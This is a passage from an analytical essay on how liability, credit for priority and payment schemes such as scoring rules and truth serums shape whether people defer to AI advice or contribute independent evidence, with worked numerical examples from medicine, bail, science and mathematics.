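The experiment covered only missed findings. A radiologist who follows a false alarm usually causes an unnecessary scan, which is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed. Liability may therefore encourage radiologists to accept the AI's alarms much more than its all-clears, and false alarms would be the errors that go unchallenged.

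A follow-up in *Nature Health* tested whether the order in which a radiologist and an AI read a scan affects perceived liability. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a patient with irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and saw no bleeding. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after getting the AI's result, and reached the same conclusion. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7% of the 282 participants' verdicts went against the radiologist who looked once, and 52.9% against the one who looked twice.

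So the radiologist who had formed a judgment before seeing the AI's advice was penalized much less for overriding it. Judging first preserves private evidence that the AI's answer might otherwise displace, and here it would also serve the radiologist's own interest. But the second version involved more work, so participants may have been rewarding the second look rather than the independent judgment. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

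### Blame without lawsuits

People generally can't sue US judges over their rulings, but voters can remove many judges from office. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studies how blame affected bail decisions in Kentucky, where a points-based checklist sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk of missing court or being arrested again. Judges could already see these risk levels when a new law in June 2011 added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law added no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

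In Albright's model, a judge's mistake is visible when someone they release commits a crime, but not when they jail someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame for visible mistakes with the legislature. This recommendation was based on risk levels judges already had, so it should have had no effect if recommendations worked only by giving judges information.

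The data covered about 131,000 cases. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of the rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored them. To account for this, Albright compared cases just below the high-risk cutoff with those just above it, before and after the law, and estimated that judges had consulted the levels in about 80% of earlier cases. After this adjustment, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions near the cutoff by 30–40%. It also had an effect in misdemeanor cases with no risk factors at all, where the "low risk" label gave the judge almost no new information.

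These results are good evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but weaker evidence that concern about blame was the reason. Judges may have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted, or followed it to save effort. Overriding it required a reason, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended otherwise.

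Elections come closer to isolating the effect of blame, because an approaching vote gives a judge no new information about whether the algorithm is right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterward. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so the extra deference seems to have done little for public safety.

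### Duties to oversee, explain and keep records

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware that people tend to rely on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. For systems that identify people from biometric data, it generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This confirmation rule is unusual because it puts the burden on those who want to follow the AI.

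Being able to override an AI doesn't make overriding it safer. Article 14 sets no penalties for mistakes and doesn't legally protect someone who overrides the AI in good faith. Monitoring the AI may also be difficult. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (2026) points out that a physician who can't see how a system reached its result will struggle to spot its errors.

The Act also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Berz notes that English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep records it was required to keep. In a 2010 case, for example, the court judged a worker's evidence more favorably because the employer had not carried out mandatory noise tests. She argues that the same principle could apply to medical AI, so hospitals should record both the AI's output and how the doctor weighed it.

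Recording an AI's warnings without doctors' reasons for rejecting them could encourage doctors to follow the AI to protect themselves from blame. A log saves the warning automatically, but the doctor's reasons are included only if she writes them down. If she doesn't, a court would see clear evidence of the warning but no explanation of why she rejected it.

### When deference is the better choice

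Some pressure to follow AI may be good for patients, because people often overrate their own evidence, as the fact-checkers did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Suppose that when the doctor in the first example feels 70% sure the AI is wrong, it is wrong only 40% of the time. Overriding it would then injure 60% of these patients, while following it would injure 40%, so the unequal penalties that make her follow it prevent harm.

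The protection from blame that an algorithm provides can also offset an existing bias. Kentucky's judges already had a reason to jail too many people, because only mistaken releases could embarrass them. A recommendation to release reduced that pressure, while a recommendation to detain would have increased it.

But a penalty for overriding also deters the people who do it well. In the bail research described earlier, about one judge in ten did better than the algorithm when overriding it. Berz argues that an AI that is better on average may still be worse for patients with rare conditions or from groups underrepresented in its training data, and a doctor who defers because of the average will repeat the AI's errors. If doctors defer for long enough, they may also lose the diagnostic skill they need to notice those errors.

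### Changing the penalties

One remedy is to protect documented dissent. If a doctor recorded a sound clinical reason for overriding the AI before anyone knew the outcome, a court could treat the decision as reasonable even if it turned out badly. In the first example, reducing the penalty for overriding from $60,000 to $20,000 would lower the threshold for overriding from 75% to 50%. The protection would have to depend on the quality of the reason, or doctors would soon learn to enter stock reasons.

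Requiring a doctor to justify following the AI as fully as overriding it would increase the blame for following bad advice, because the AI's advice would be harder to use as an excuse. Raising the penalty for following bad advice to $60,000 would also bring the threshold to 50%. The higher penalty would give the doctor more reason to check, since she would lose more from any mistake, but it could also discourage her from using a helpful AI or lead her to order needless tests. Writing a justification for every routine answer would take much of the time AI saves. A hospital could instead ask for reasons only in high-stakes cases and in a random sample of the rest.

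Publishing the AI's error rates would be cheaper. In the brain-bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false cut the share who sided with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. The effect was much smaller in the cancer case. If an AI's alarms were nearly always right, publishing its error rate would presumably make overriding it look worse.

Making the supplier liable would address free-riding, because a supplier that paid for injuries at every hospital would gain from preventing all of them. The costs now fall mostly on physicians and hospitals, according to Gerke, and Medical Economics notes that vendor contracts can shift liability before a case reaches court. Suing the supplier is also hard because AI's opacity makes it difficult to prove that an error was foreseeable, according to Stanford HAI (2024), which reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about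 injuries involving software. The EU has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, but its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products sold after December 9, 2026.

Supplier liability could make defensive deference worse if it replaced the doctor's liability. If the supplier paid most of the cost of bad advice, so that following it cost the doctor $5,000 instead of $20,000, she would have to be 92% sure the AI was wrong before overriding it. To avoid this, the penalty for overriding would also have to fall, or the supplier's liability would have to be added to the doctor's.

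None of these changes helps a doctor who has doubts but follows the AI anyway. Following it may be the right decision if it is usually more accurate than she is. Her doubts could still help the hospital find a shared error. But if she writes in the patient's chart that her examination pointed the other way and the AI turns out to be wrong, her note becomes evidence that she ignored a warning sign, so she is safer writing nothing. US law already protects some reports that hospitals send to patient safety organizations from being used in lawsuits, and a hospital could collect doubts about AI advice through the same channel.

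## Does credit for being first keep neglected research approaches alive?

A scientist who is right when the AI is wrong may become famous, while a doctor usually gains little. The *priority rule*, a custom of science, gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Someone who pursues an idea that everyone else has dismissed has no rivals for the credit if it works. Science therefore rewards dissent more when more people share a mistake, much as a market does, but the dissenter doesn't need anyone to bet against.

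The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1957 that scientists' property rights amount only to "the recognition by others" of their part in a discovery (quoted in Hill and Stein, 2025, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*). Scientists can rarely sell basic research, so they give it away by publishing it and get credit in return.

Philosophers later argued that credit also affects which ideas scientists work on. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. Each has a better chance with X-ray photographs than with guesswork and toy models, so chemists who care only about the truth all use X-rays. If X-rays can't reveal the structure, these chemists never find it. In a neighboring country, the chemists want to win a prize. Some try the models because they have fewer rivals there, and one finds the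 answer.

Kitcher also gives a real example. In the 1920s and 1930s, physics seemed to rule out the theory that continents move, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing it. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their stubbornness, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) uses the same idea to explain why only the first discoverer is rewarded. A second discovery usually adds little, so society does best when the reward spreads scientists across different approaches in a way that makes a first success likely.

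### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose ten researchers each have to choose between approaches A and B, only one of which can be right. If n people work on an approach, it succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^n) for A and 0.3 × (1 − 0.7^n) for B. However many people join, the chance of success can't exceed 60% for A or 30% for B, and each newcomer raises it by less than the one before. As in Kitcher's model, everyone working on the successful approach has an equal chance of getting the credit.

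| People on A | People on B | Chance that the group succeeds | Each A researcher's chance of credit | Each B researcher's chance of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58% | 5.8% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 67% | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 72% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| 7 | 3 | 75% | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 76% | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 75% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

If everyone backs the likelier approach, the group succeeds 58% of the time. But the first person to switch to B raises her chance of credit from 5.8% to 9.0%, and a second person also gains by switching. A third would lower her chance from 7.1% to 6.6%. Credit-seekers therefore settle with eight people on the likelier approach and two on B, and the group succeeds 72% of the time.

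The best split is six and four, which succeeds 76% of the time. Credit-seekers stop short of it because part of what each one gains is credit that a colleague would otherwise have received. The eighth person on A raises the group's chance of success by only 1.5 percentage points and would raise it by 4.4 points on B, but that person still has a better chance of getting credit on A.

Kitcher gives a formula for the best split. If an approach succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−sn)), where s measures how quickly extra people help, the best number of people on A out of a total of N is

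N/2 + ln(p_A/p_B) / (2s).

Here s is 0.357, which gives 5.97. The second term doesn't depend on N, so the best split gets closer to half and half as the community grows.

Strevens also considers rewarding scientists according to how much they add to their approach's chance of success, which would produce the ideal split in this example. He prefers the priority rule because it sends more people to the approach with more potential, which helps when both approaches might succeed and the second success would be nearly worthless. In this example, only one can succeed, and the priority rule sends too many people to A.

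Credit can also fail to draw anyone to a neglected approach. Kitcher points out that some approaches need a minimum number of people to have much chance of working, so nobody gains by switching first. He suggests that powerful laboratory heads can help, because they can move a whole team at once. If B is hopeless with fewer than three people, a lone researcher would stay on A, but the head of a three-person laboratory would raise its members' combined chance of credit from 17.5% to 19.7% by moving them to B.

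### When everyone trusts the same forecast

Researchers seeking credit will work on B only if they think it has a reasonable chance of success. Suppose all ten ask the same AI about the two approaches, and it wrongly gives the figures as 0.8 and 0.1 instead of 0.6 and 0.3. Each researcher then expects a 7.8% chance of credit from joining everyone else on A, and only a 3% chance from working on B alone. Nobody works on B, and the group's true chance of success falls back to 58%.

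A smaller error would have the same effect. If the two figures still add up to 0.9, the last researcher abandons B once people estimate its figure at below about 0.22.

A funder who believed the AI completely would do less damage. Even with figures of 0.8 and 0.1, a ninth and tenth person on A would add so little that the funder would do better to put two people on B. The group would then succeed 72% of the time, even though the funder was just as wrong as the researchers. Reserving some money for unpopular approaches therefore protects against a shared error in a way that credit alone doesn't.

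Two skeptics would be enough for the same result. If two of the ten researchers had independent evidence that the original figures were right, both would choose B. The first would have a 9.0% chance of credit if she were the only one working on B, compared with 5.8% if everyone worked on A. So the priority rule rewards people for checking the AI's forecast. But they would still need salaries and equipment, and may not get them if the people who award grants rely on the same AI.

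In the example, the group gets only one attempt. In real research, years of failure with A would make people doubt the forecast, so the error might cause a long delay rather than permanent failure.

In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) objected that the argument that credit keeps neglected approaches alive assumes scientists know too much. In the models of Kitcher and Strevens, everyone knows how many people are working on each approach and how likely each is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, and limited how many colleagues each one could see. The fewer colleagues they could see, the more of them chose the easier project. When each could see only a small group of colleagues, nobody worked on the harder one.

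They then let scientists disagree about how difficult the projects were, while keeping the average belief correct. Between 1% and 12% of the 500 scientists ended up on the wrong project, depending on the settings. These errors partly canceled out because some scientists overrated the harder project while others underrated it, but an error that everyone got from the same AI would not cancel out.

Muldoon and Weisberg also doubted that a large community would agree on the chances of success, because they saw no mechanism to coordinate people's starting beliefs. A widely used AI adviser could be such a mechanism. It might also show researchers how crowded each approach is, which would help solve the first problem. How well credit then spread researchers across approaches would depend on how good the shared forecast was.

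Even leading experts can be far off in such forecasts. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report, the mathematician Terence Tao estimated in the autumn of 2026 that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, around 2050, but the proof came about a month after his estimate.

### What second place is worth

The more researchers lose by coming second, the more strongly credit pushes them away from crowded problems. Hill and Stein measured this loss in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing, researchers upload each structure to a public database, which keeps it hidden until the paper appears. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any of them had published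 it. These races involved about 5% of all projects.

Teams that came second got less credit than the winners, but still a substantial share. The losing team's paper was only 2.6% less likely to be published, but nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. It received 21% fewer citations than the winning paper, or 44% of the two papers' total. Scientists on losing teams also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and the newcomers among them 34% fewer. Races weren't decided at random, but Hill and Stein found that the outcome was hard to predict from the teams' records.

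Scientists think the penalty is much larger. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents expected a losing paper to get 59% fewer citations. They also put the chance of being beaten to publication after submitting a paper at 27%, when it was about 3%.

Researchers may choose neglected problems because of these fears. If everyone who worked on a successful approach got full credit, whether or not they came first, researchers would lose nothing by joining a crowded field, and all ten in the example would choose A. Some journals now give scooped authors a grace period in which they can still publish. This is kinder to them and should reduce rushing, but it also gives researchers less reason to work on something else.

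The losing paper in a race is also independent evidence, because a structure is more likely to be right if two teams reached it without knowing of each other. Hill and Stein note that later papers on a solved structure mostly confirm the first, and that top journals rarely accept a paper whose authors lost the race before submitting it. So the priority rule rewards independent work while the answer is unknown, but rewards confirming the answer much less.

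In the example, someone who shows that approach B is a dead end gets no credit, although the finding would save other people years. One possible remedy is to pay people separately for finding errors in published work.

### Haste and secrecy

Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after its discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work." Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether competition has that effect on work on protein structures. They used what researchers knew about each protein before starting work on it to predict how many citations its structure would attract, then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

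The promising structures were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, measured by how well the model of the protein fits the experimental data. The pattern was weaker among federally funded groups whose job was to cover many kinds of protein and who cared less about publishing first, which suggests that quality wasn't lower only because important proteins are harder to work on. In a survey experiment that included other sciences, researchers also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project when told that it was competitive.

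Later teams eventually made up for most of the lost quality, but usually by running a new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

Races also encourage secrecy. In the survey of structural biologists, 80% said they rarely or never share findings before a journal publishes them. Secrecy keeps the teams' evidence independent, but it also hides how many teams are working on a problem, and some of them would switch to another one if they knew.

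### Has AI narrowed what scientists study?

The largest study of AI and the range of research topics finds that AI helps individual careers but narrows that range. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; later version accepted by *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI methods, checked it against experts' judgments, and identified 310,957 such papers.

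Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.37 years sooner.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how wide an area each sample of papers covered. This width was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields.

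Papers that used AI also led to less connected research. When several papers cite the same earlier work, some of them usually cite each other. This happened 22% less often when the earlier work used AI, which suggests that researchers were following the same popular paper without building on one another's work. Some of these papers were unusually similar, so researchers may have unknowingly duplicated work.

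The amount of available data mattered much more to where scientists used AI than a topic's popularity or funding, which explained little. In the ten-researcher example, this is like having a tool that speeds up work on A but not on B.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Hao and colleagues can't fully separate the effects of AI from differences between the people who adopt it and those who don't. They left out mathematics and computer science, most of their evidence comes from before chatbots, and they describe their results on generative AI as preliminary. Above all, they studied AI as a research tool, so they didn't test whether scientists who ask a chatbot what to work on choose the same topics.

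AI can also widen the range of topics when it provides data that didn't exist before. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold2, a system that predicts protein structures without an experiment. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions almost overnight. Basic research on proteins with no known structure then rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins with one. Early drug development showed no such shift.

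The two findings are compatible. If researchers go where the data are, an AI that needs data will draw them to familiar topics, and an AI that supplies data about neglected topics will draw them to those topics.

Researchers also kept gathering their own evidence after AlphaFold. They determined protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and seem to have used the predictions to help. An experiment that starts from a prediction isn't completely independent of it, but it can still show that the prediction was wrong.

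### Who gets credit for an AI's proof?

AI has disrupted the reward for being first more in mathematics than in any other field. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) reports that language models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Readers can therefore infer less about a person from that person's list of published theorems.

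The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how unclear credit has become. According to DeepTech, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved a more general conjecture in about six weeks, and that the Riemann hypothesis followed directly. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent members of the Lean community confirmed that the proof passed this check, but people had not yet worked out how the argument goes. If someone later explains why the proof works, that person would get little credit under the priority rule, even though mathematicians may learn more from the explanation than from the code.

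At almost the same time, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem alone for nearly 12 years hurriedly released an unfinished manuscript. Hill and Stein found this kind of haste in biology, but here the rival could do years of work in weeks.

Fame may also affect how credit is divided. In the protein races Hill and Stein studied, a well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. If readers treat leading AI companies like famous laboratories, an unknown mathematician who beats one to a result could still get less than half the attention.

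Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to give up what they call an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records. They propose that universities judge candidates more by talks, discussion, oral examination and collaborative work. This would reward people for understanding a result, no matter who or what found it. But a hiring committee can compare publication lists from hundreds of strangers more easily than it can talk mathematics with them, and impressions in conversation may favor people the committee already knows. Without credit for being first, people would also lose the incentive to try neglected approaches, unless committees deliberately rewarded unusual choices.

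The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Tao expects proofs, once scarce, could arrive faster than people can review them. Mathematicians would then have to decide which results matter and what research should aim for. A computer can check whether a proof is correct but can't check those decisions in the same way, so even in mathematics, a shared error about which questions deserve attention could go uncorrected.

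### Toward neglected problems or out of research?

When AI works quickly on popular problems, people could move to neglected ones or leave research. In an extension of the ten-researcher example, either can happen, depending on what the AI can do and who gets the credit. In the table, a company's AI earns credit as people do, in proportion to the work it does. In the last two rows, people leave research if their chance of credit is below 5%.

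| What AI does | Where the ten people go | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 on A, 2 on B | 72% |
| Triples each person's work on both approaches | 7 on A, 3 on B | 89% |
| Triples each person's work on A only | 8 on A, 2 on B | 75% |
| A company's AI does the work of 20 people on A | 10 on B | 89% |
| The same, but people can leave | 4 on B, 6 leave | 83% |
| The AI does the work of 20 people on each approach | 10 leave | 90% |

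If a tool sped up only the popular approach, A, nobody would switch to B. A few people with the tool could do nearly everything worth doing on A, so the best split would be four on A and six on B, which would succeed 86% of the time. But the credit for A would be as large as before, and eight people would still compete for it. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that scientists who use AI crowd into topics with plenty of data.

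An AI that competes for the credit drives people to B. It also cuts each person's chance of credit from about 7% to 3%, so some of them may prefer another career. When the AI can do both kinds of work, everyone leaves. The group's chance of success is then the highest in the table, but only because the example assumes that A and B are the only approaches worth trying. If the AI has overlooked a third, nobody is left to pursue it.

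Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, collected anonymous answers from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions. DeepTech reports that nearly 70% of the 268 respondents had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics, and that more than three-quarters said the speed of AI's progress was reducing their motivation. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic job.

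Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, says this is what a dying field looks like, but the survey doesn't support so strong a claim. The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also asked about a change in probability, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 80% would count among the 70%. Nobody yet knows how many will leave. On the other hand, people answered before the Riemann proof, so the results may understate how worried they are now.

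In the same survey, more than half of the respondents who used AI for research said they didn't like doing so, yet over 60% paid for a subscription themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. If DeepTech is right, competition for credit is pushing young mathematicians toward the same few models, whatever its effect on the problems they choose.

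In the natural sciences, Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 in other teams. Larger teams may just have been less likely to use AI. But if AI does take over beginners' work, there will be fewer places for the newcomers who would have to become expert enough to judge its results.

Evidence that mathematicians are moving to neglected problems is harder to find. Etingof and Gerovitch expect AI to open up much more mathematics for people to explore, but that is a hope about the future. The clearest example so far of researchers turning to neglected subjects comes from AlphaFold, which gave other people a starting point for discoveries without reducing the credit they could get for making them.

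## Can scoring rules and truth serums pay for evidence the AI lacks?

Credit for being first goes to people who make whole discoveries, but much useful evidence is smaller, such as a reason to think a forecast is ten points too high. A company or public agency can pay for such evidence directly, but it needs a formula that pays only for what a person adds to the AI's answer, since anyone can submit that answer without doing any work.

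### Paying for forecasts

If the outcome will eventually become known, a sponsor can use a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting what they believe. The two best-known rules score a forecaster who gave an event probability p as follows:

| Rule | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln p | ln(1 − p) |
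| Quadratic | −(1 − p)² | −p² |

A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a logarithmic score of q·ln p + (1 − q)·ln(1 − p), which is highest when p = q. The expected quadratic score is also highest there, so both rules are "proper", meaning they favor honest reports. The main difference is that the logarithmic penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. The choice of rule can matter, since *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that AI models trained on different proper rules ended up with different strengths.

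Suppose an investment fund wants to know whether regulators will approve a drug this year. A publicly available AI puts the chance at 90%, and events it rates at 90% happen 90% of the time. The fund pays forecasters $100 for each unit of logarithmic score above what a forecast of 50% would have earned. Someone who copies the AI earns about $37 on average. If a thousand people copy it, the fund spends about $37,000 on average for a forecast it already had.

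The fund can avoid this by subtracting the AI's score from the forecaster's, so copying earns nothing. Suppose a forecaster reads the trial documents, weighs them together with the AI's answer, and believes the chance is 60%.

| Report | Payoff if approved | Payoff if not approved | Average if 60% is right | Average if 90% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.41 | +1.39 | +0.31 | −0.23 |

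An honest report of 60% earns her an expected $31. Someone who has no evidence and reports 60% merely to differ from the AI loses an average of $23. In general, if the AI's probability is a, an honest report of q has an expected gain of

q·ln(q/a) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − a)),

which is never negative and is zero only when q = a. Under the quadratic rule, the expected gain is (q − a)², or 0.09 here.

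Subtracting the AI's score stops the fund from paying forecasters who merely copy the AI, and the fund can use the savings to pay more for each unit of improvement. The subtraction does not by itself make research more rewarding, because nothing the forecaster reports can change the AI's score. Under the fund's first formula, she would also have expected $31 more from reporting 60% than from reporting 90%.

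Similarly, *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal* (2025) proposes scoring players in a weather forecasting competition by how much information they add to a baseline drawn from a large set of computer forecasts.

### When the gain covers the cost

The forecaster has to decide whether to read the trial documents without knowing whether they will contradict the AI. They usually won't, so her expected gain from reading them is much smaller than 0.31. Suppose the documents point to the right answer 80% of the time, their errors are unrelated to the AI's, and reading them takes $20 worth of her time.

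| AI's forecast | Average gain from reading | Payment per unit needed to cover $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.193 | $104 |
| 90% | 0.073 | $275 |
| 99% | 0.008 | $2,437 |

At $100 per unit, nobody would read the documents in any of these cases. The sponsor has to pay far more per unit when the AI is confident, which is also when a mistake would surprise people most.

Risk aversion is another problem because it pulls the forecaster's report back toward the AI's. At $100 per unit, if she reports 60%, she has a 60% chance of losing $41 and a 40% chance of winning $139. If she has only $200 and logarithmic utility (a standard model of risk aversion), she does best by reporting about 72%.

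Many sponsors also can't make forecasters pay when they lose. If the fund waived losses, someone who agreed with the AI could report 0% and win $230 in the one case in ten where regulators rejected the drug. The fund would pay her $23 on average for a forecast she didn't believe. It could instead give forecasters a starting balance and deduct their losses, but copiers would then sign up to collect the balance.

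It also takes many questions to show skill. With evidence like the trial documents and AI forecasts of 90%, a forecaster would have to answer about 110 questions before her average gain was twice its standard error. Paying only the top scorers would save money but encourage forecasters to exaggerate, as with the analysts who competed to forecast sales.

### Paying for each change to a shared forecast

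If ten people read the same documents, a fund that compares each of them with the AI pays for the same evidence ten times. The economist Robin Hanson's *market scoring rule* avoids this by comparing each person with the forecast just before theirs. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the logarithmic version, in which someone who moves the probability of an event from p to p′ receives

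b·ln(p′/p)

if it happens. If it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities of its not happening. The sponsor chooses b, which sets the stakes.

Suppose the fund starts the market at the AI's 90% and sets b at $100. Ann reads the trial documents and moves the forecast to 60%. Ben then learns of trouble at the factory and moves it to 40%. Cal has nothing to add.

| Trader | Change | If approved | If not approved |
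|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% to 60% | −$41 | +$139 |
| Ben | 60% to 40% | −$41 | +$41 |
| Cal | None | $0 | $0 |
| All traders together | 90% to 40% | −$81 | +$179 |

Cal earns nothing by agreeing with Ben, just as Ann would have earned nothing by agreeing with the AI. The rule therefore pays for evidence that neither the AI nor earlier traders supplied. The fund's total bill depends only on the first and last forecasts and can't exceed $230, however many people take part.

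This arrangement also helps a doctor who has evidence against a hospital program but can't find anyone to bet with. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) describes an automated market maker that sets prices and trades with anyone who wants to. The sponsor covers the market maker's losses, so the doctor doesn't need an opponent who is willing to lose money.

Scoring rules make honesty the best strategy only under certain conditions. Under the logarithmic rule, according to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a trader moves the price to what they believe if they are risk-neutral and care only about their current trade. A trader who plans to trade again may gain by misleading others first and correcting the price later.

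The rule also rewards speed. If Ben had read the same documents as Ann, he would have earned nothing from them, like a scientist who makes a discovery second. And as in the Grossman–Stiglitz model, people have no incentive to gather evidence that costs more than it can still earn. The sponsor can raise b to make such evidence worth gathering, but the most the sponsor might have to pay rises in proportion.

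### When nobody learns the right answer

Scoring rules don't work for questions that no later event will settle, such as whether an essay argues its case well. For these questions, *peer prediction* pays people based on how their reports compare with other people's.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published the original method in 2005. Suppose half of all essays deserve to pass, and two graders who read carefully are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. When the first grader reports "pass," the method converts her report into a forecast that the second has a 68% chance of reporting "pass" too. It then uses a proper scoring rule to score that forecast against the second grader's report. If the second grader is honest, the first expects a logarithmic score of −0.63 for reporting what she found and −0.90 for reporting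 the opposite.

The sponsor has to know the 68% in advance. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removes that requirement by also asking respondents to predict how others will answer. His method gives high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. A respondent who gives answer k scores

ln(x_k / y_k) + α·Σ_j x_j·ln(z_j / x_j).

Here x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and z_j is the respondent's own prediction for answer j. The first part of the score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second, which the sponsor weights by α, rewards accurate predictions.

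Suppose a hospital asks its nurses whether they ever ignore the sepsis program's alerts. On average the nurses predict that 15% will say yes, but 30% do. "Yes" then scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 and "no" scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19, even though "no" is much more common. Nurses can expect to score better by answering honestly, even if they think they are in the minority. A nurse who ignores alerts knows that at least one person does, so she tends to expect more of it than her colleagues do. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than they predict.

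The method seems to work on a small scale. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, and a third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize invented items, and paying people according to their scores made them more honest.

### What a free AI answer does to these payments

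Suppose the two graders can now consult an AI that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to their own, and the sponsor pays them for agreeing with each other.

| | The other grader reads the essay | The other grader copies the AI |
|---|---|---|
| She reads the essay | They agree 68% of the time | 74% |
| She copies the AI | 74% | 100% |

Copying earns the grader more whatever the other grader does, and it saves her the trouble of reading. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, a grader who expected the other to read honestly would do better to read honestly too, because copying would match an honest grader's answer only 62% of the time. But two graders who both copied would still always agree. The employee who handed in the AI's estimate because she expected her boss to consult the same AI was in a similar position.

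The truth serum has the same weakness. Honest graders in a large group average 0.13 on the first part of Prelec's formula, whereas a lone grader who copies the 90% AI gets 0.22. If everyone copies and expects everyone else to, no answer is surprising, so they all score zero on that part, but they have done no work. The serum can also reward copying that people fail to anticipate. If respondents predict that 40% will give the AI's answer and 60% do, that answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. *Collective Revelation* points out that such results assume people's beliefs come from independent random events, which is not true of people who have asked the same AI.

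Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied payment methods that rely only on people's reports and don't require the sponsor to know in advance how those reports are related. They proved that for any such method, there are situations in which everyone is better off reporting a shared signal that takes little effort to observe than reporting the truth. When students grade one another's essays, for example, such signals include length, formatting and obvious grammatical errors.

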